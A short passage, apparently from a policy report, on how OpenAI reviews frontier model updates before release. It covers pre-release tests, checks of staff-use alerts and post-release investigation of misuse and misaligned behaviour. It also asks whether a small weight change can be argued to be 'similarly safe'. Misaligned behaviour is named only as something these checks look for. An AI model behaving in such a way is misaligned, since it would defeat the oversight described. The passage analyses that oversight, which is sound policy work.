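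The reviews described there apply to a frontier model being prepared for release, with no exemption for an update on a narrow subject. After these tests, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI also re-examines alerts from staff use before public release to look for changes in the model's behaviour, and it investigates misuse and misaligned behaviour after release.

These documents bind only one company, and they leave some room to argue that an update is local. A developer could try to show that an updated model is "similarly safe" because the change in its weights is small and well constrained. To convince others, it would need a record of how often updates that looked just as harmless turned out to be safe, and no developer has yet published one.
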